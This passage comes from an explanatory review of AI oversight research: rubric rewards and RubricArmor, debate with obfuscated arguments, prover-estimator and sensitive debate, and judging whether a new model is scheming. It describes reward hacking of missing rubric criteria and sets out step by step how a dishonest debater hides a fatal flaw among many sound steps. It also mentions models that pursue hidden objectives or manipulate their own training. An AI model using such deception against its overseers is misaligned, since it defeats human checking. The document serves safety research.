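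A developer could also add an overall rating to the rubric score, so that faults missing from the rubric still lower the reward. If a perfectly accurate overall rating made up half the reward in the effort example, the reply that earned the policy the most reward would have a true quality of 4.32, close to the maximum of 4.47. Sparrow's reward similarly combined rules with people's general preferences.

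But this remedy works only as well as the overall judgement, which is often unreliable on hard tasks. Training on the ratings of a lay reader impressed by long, confident replies would push the policy further in the wrong direction. In the study of checklists for everyday requests, training on a model's overall ratings alone made the policy slightly worse on every benchmark. Overall ratings may be safer for detecting problems than for training. The panel's preferences without a rubric revealed the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' policies partly because the policies had never been trained on those preferences.

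### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method in *Rubric Armor*, searches for missing criteria before a policy can take advantage of them. For each prompt, a model writes a first rubric, and then the following steps repeat up to seven times:

1. An attacker writes a reply that should meet every criterion but fail the task in some important way, and describes the fault.
2. A grader checks that the reply earns full marks.
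3. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The grader confirms that the reply now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria are still sound.

The process stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. In the Paris example, the repair adds a check on the city's location.

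Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from nine existing sets. In each pair, one answer was known or judged to be better. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompt scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1% with the same model. The method in *Chasing the Tail* refines criteria by comparing strong answers, and it reached 74.0%.

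The improvement did not come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests. Writing the bad reply was also important. When the attacker only described possible faults, accuracy reached 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets it fell below that of the original rubrics. When the model wrote replies without trying to hide a fault in them, accuracy reached 72.8%.

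The researchers then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. On HealthBench-Hard, the seven-billion-parameter policy's average score rose from 28.9 to 32.2, while the best of the other methods reached 30.8. The policies did not appear to sacrifice communication for completeness. The same policy's communication score rose from 52.7 to 56.3, while three of the four other methods lowered it.

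GPT-4.1 judged all these results, and no people compared the trained policies' answers. The researchers say they have only indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking, because they did not measure how often the policies exploited a missing criterion. They also warn that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

The attacker, the quality judge, the repair model and the reviewer are all copies of one model with different instructions. They can find faults that the model can recognise but left out of the first rubric, but they are unlikely to find gaps in its knowledge. If the model has not learned that St John's wort weakens warfarin, the attacker will probably not use the herb as a hidden fault.

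## Can every part pass while the whole is wrong?

The attacker in RubricArmor knows which fault it has hidden, but in a long argument, even the debater who introduced a fault may not know where it is. Every step that anyone checks can then pass even though the conclusion is false.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe meeting this problem while testing debate with people. The debaters argued about physics questions before judges who read attentively but knew too little physics to settle the questions alone. Dishonest debaters first got away with simpler tricks, such as using an ambiguous word and deciding later what it had meant. The researchers changed the rules to stop these tricks, but no change stopped what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

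A debater can build one by repeating a few steps:

1. Take an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of these two statements in the same way.

The subclaim must be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has introduced enough false claims to support the answer.

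Formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that nobody can settle and is as likely to be true as false. The debater claims "A" and "A implies F", which together would prove F. Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split both claims again using other unsettled statements, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

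If one of 1,000 steps is flawed, a judge who checks 50 at random will find the flaw 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, every step the judge checks is sound. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

Debate was supposed to make this search unnecessary. In the dispute about how many primes lie below a million, 20 rounds were enough because the opponent could always say which half of the range had the wrong count. The opponent can't narrow down the error this way in an obfuscated argument. A physicist might see that an answer violates the conservation of energy, but if the argument never mentions energy, the physicist can't tell from this which of 1,000 steps is wrong. The physicist can honestly say only that any given step has a small chance of being false.

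### Why honest arguments can look the same

A judge could refuse to accept any long argument that depends on every step being correct, but for some true conclusions that may be the only kind of argument a lay person can follow. An expert often reaches a conclusion quickly by using concepts the judge lacks, and to explain it to the judge has to replace each concept with many simpler steps.

The honest arguments in the physics debates were long. Two of them had about 30 claims each, even with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for any one of the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

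A dishonest opponent can also attack a true argument by insisting that it must contain a flaw somewhere. The judge then sees much the same debate whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater trusts a complicated argument, and the other distrusts it without pointing to a mistake. Checking a few steps is unlikely to reveal which kind of argument it is, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct, as they all are in an honest one.

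The honest debater could still win by persuading the judge that a competent opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But the debater's confidence may come from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to defend step by step. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an indistinguishable obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some may have been easier to find than they seemed.

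### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography that nobody had factored when they wrote. A quick calculation can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The honest debater therefore says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors and supports this with the calculation and a proof that the method is reliable.

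The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater likewise says that one step of the honest proof must be wrong, but that it is hard to know which.

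Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would itself defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than finding a factor. The opponent's failure to find a mistake is therefore evidence for the proof, while a failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. They expected the physics arguments to be harder to tell apart, because the honest and dishonest versions used the same kind of reasoning.

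*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to expose this kind of bluff. The honest debater multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, it has claimed knowledge it lacks. But the method requires test problems that look like the real ones and have known answers. The post gives a counterexample from cryptography in which creating such a problem is too hard. Its authors had not found a way to make the method work in general.

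### The same problem without an opponent

Iterated amplification has no dishonest debater, but a person can still split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. Suppose the person asks, for each of 1,000 ranges, whether it contains a prime factor of a huge number. If the number has only two prime factors, the model could answer "no" every time and be right at least 998 times, but the combined answers would falsely imply that the number is prime.

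One of the researchers explained in a reply under *Debate update* that a tree of sub-questions leading to a wrong answer in this way can look the same as one leading to a right answer, unless someone unpacks the whole tree. The reason for training a model to answer directly was to avoid that work.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust two kinds of argument: those short enough for a search with the available computing power to find a single flaw, and robust ones, which lead to a wrong conclusion only if many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions have neither kind of argument to support them.

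### Making the arguer find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. The prover makes the argument. The estimator does not have to find a false step, only to say how likely the steps are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
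2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and this becomes the next claim to split.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

The prover earns points by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In every round but the last, the error is the difference between the estimator's probability for the current claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. In the last round, it is the difference between the estimator's probability and the person's judgement. Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that lies early and tells the truth later loses more than it gained.

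Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average, it gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average, so a prover that can't locate its own mistake can't expect to gain by challenging the estimates.

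Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can guarantee itself a certain average reward if it can answer all its subclaims and its argument is stable, a condition explained below. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the reward for false answers close to zero. The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover.

The bound grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round, q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten, so each claim must be split into only a few parts. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so a judge can't rely on the result of any single debate.

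### What counts as a stable argument

An estimator can defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on every step. If the argument needs all 1,000 of its steps to hold, a 0.1% chance of error in each is enough to make the conclusion certainly false, provided that exactly one step always fails. The honest prover can then show only that the estimator was off by 0.1 percentage points on some step, which earns the prover almost nothing.

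The proof therefore requires the prover's argument to be stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the highest chance of error in any one subclaim, and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors. The condition must hold no matter how the errors are related. For an argument in which all 1,000 steps must be correct, ρ is 1,000.

Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies found effective. If there are 60 studies, 40 favour the drug, and it loses its majority only if at least ten of those are wrong. If a random ten of the 40 were always wrong, the drug would always lose its majority, and each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong. So ρ is 1/0.25, or 4.

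Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. For mathematics, where a single wrong step can ruin a proof, they suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The debate protocol would then handle the claims that rest on evidence.

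An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by each subclaim's probability given the others, instead of by its overall probability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

### How much does this resolve?

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) on an online forum, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. The protocol did not solve the examples in the original post, where the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can always reject both kinds to avoid being fooled.

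Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why this was not a significant advance. The protocol showed that obfuscation can only reduce the number of true answers debate can confirm, whereas many people had feared that it would also let false answers win. But Irving agreed with Barnes. These positions are compatible. The protocol makes debate safer, but nobody knows how often it would make debate useful, because nobody knows how many true claims have stable arguments.

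Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments could plausibly have argued better by using more independent lines of evidence. But a model may also know things that no short, stable argument supports. One suggested example is a translation by a model that learned the language only from patterns in its texts.

Irving added that the two debaters must have similar knowledge and abilities. A much stronger prover could work through arguments that the estimator couldn't assess.

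*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) clarifies the role of stability with a simpler protocol. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the arguer loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to examine. Subclaims that matter more to the conclusion are more likely to be picked.

Suppose the arguer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that the claim is true if most of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported or wrong, so checking one at random finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If the arguer instead says that 50 of the 99 support it, one error could change the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the arguer loses if the argument is that fragile.

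The saving grows with the size of the argument. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, three levels of splitting produce 970,299 pieces. If ρ is 4 at every level, one debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and about 190 debates are enough to catch it 95% of the time. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one applies to each question separately.

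Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking the judge questions. The number of questions must therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps when every step has to hold. This supports Barnes's caution, since most of the arguments that worried her required every step to hold. The proof leaves open whether a protocol could do better by using what the debaters know.

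### First experiments

The only direct test among these 2026 studies did not get far enough to show whether the protocol works. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and larger models replaced the human judge.

The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and showed no clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In one debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%.

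Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the rewards and what models can learn from them, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But they also list the small models and short debates among their limitations, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The researchers trained the estimator on verdicts about individual subclaims, which would be unavailable for an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

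Ordinary criticism works better when the critic can point to something specific. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which one model proposed an answer to a programming or visual logic problem and defended it. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic's response to the proposer's raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

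The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. On code, for example, a critic could name an input on which the program failed. The study did not test obfuscated arguments, which would give the judge no such objection to check even if the critic recognised that the answer was wrong.

### Parts that still need judgement

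The problems so far come from a false step that nobody finds. Bowkis and colleagues point to difficulties that remain even when nobody is trying to win an argument. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI model is safe to use. Someone then has to combine the results to estimate the probability that the new model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective.

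Splitting up a safety assessment of a new model produces some sub-questions that experts can settle, such as whether the code for an experiment is correct, and others that remain matters of opinion. For example, researchers may experiment on a model that they deliberately gave a hidden objective. Experts can agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much the results apply to the new model, which may have learned its objectives in a different way. If they misjudge this, any safety estimate that relies on the experiment may be wrong.

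Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all assume that a person can answer each of the smallest questions clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this holds for research of this kind. In the earlier experiments where sub-questions drifted from the question being judged, someone could fix the problem by writing better sub-questions. That is harder here, because people may disagree about which sub-questions are the right ones.

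### Evidence that fails together

Even correct judgements about each part can produce a badly wrong estimate of the whole. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. A reader who treats the papers as independent would conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same false theory of how AI agents behave, they can all be wrong.

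Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose each study still has a 20% chance of being wrong, but they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is false. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, about half a million times higher.

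| Number of studies | Chance that all are wrong, if independent | Chance that all are wrong, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

A reviewer who puts each study's chance of being wrong at 20% gets every row right and errs only in multiplying the figures. Adding more studies of the same kind can't bring the chance that they are all wrong below 5%, but adding a single study that doesn't depend on the assumption could. If that study also has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all wrong falls to about 1%.

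A set of true statements can also mislead when the writer puts events in the wrong order, but a reader with the original story can check the order. Shared assumptions may be so familiar that nobody lists them. Human reviewers have biases in common, but AI agents may make the problem worse because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

Checking pairs of studies for similarities isn't enough either, because some connections may appear only when someone considers several papers together. Similarly, if two people each toss a coin, you need both results to know whether the coins match. Connections between papers can also change. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

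This problem also affects prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving originally argued that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but they asked whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. In the revised protocol, the estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers, so it can express the possibility that all the studies fail together. But the person at the end judges only one subclaim, and checking one study does not show whether the others share its faults.

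The stability condition allows for shared errors, but this weakens its guarantee. In the drug example, ρ is 4, so if each study has a 20% chance of being wrong, the condition guarantees only that the majority is wrong at most 80% of the time. A stronger guarantee would require knowing how the errors are related.

Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such methods might help. However, people can only draw the dependences they know about. An agent could instead pick a few key papers, which leaves fewer connections to consider, but people then have to trust the agent's choice.

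### When splitting still helps

Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition can be useful when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment is but still find its relevance easier to judge than whether a new model is scheming.

The parts may have to be much easier than the whole, though. Suppose experts judge a whole question correctly 60% of the time, and the split version requires four correct judgements with independent errors. To do better with the split version, experts must judge each part correctly more than 88% of the time, since 0.88⁴ is about 0.6. If their errors tend to occur together, a lower accuracy on each part would be enough.

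Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to study how well people and AI handle such tasks. One is to use finished research that a model did not see in training, so that the outcome is known but the model can't recall it. Researchers could also test how well models predict sets of related events. A model that treats the events as independent would do badly even if its probability for each one were accurate. Tests that compare lay people's judgements with experts' could use tasks whose pieces of evidence are related in complicated ways.

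They also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how much information those studies had kept. People would have fewer results to check and combine. However, the new studies could score well and still repeat a false assumption, because the original conclusions would contain it too.

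In another proposed test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find the errors with an agent's help. The test could also cover shared assumptions if the first team built the same false premise into every paper and left the reasoning in each one sound.
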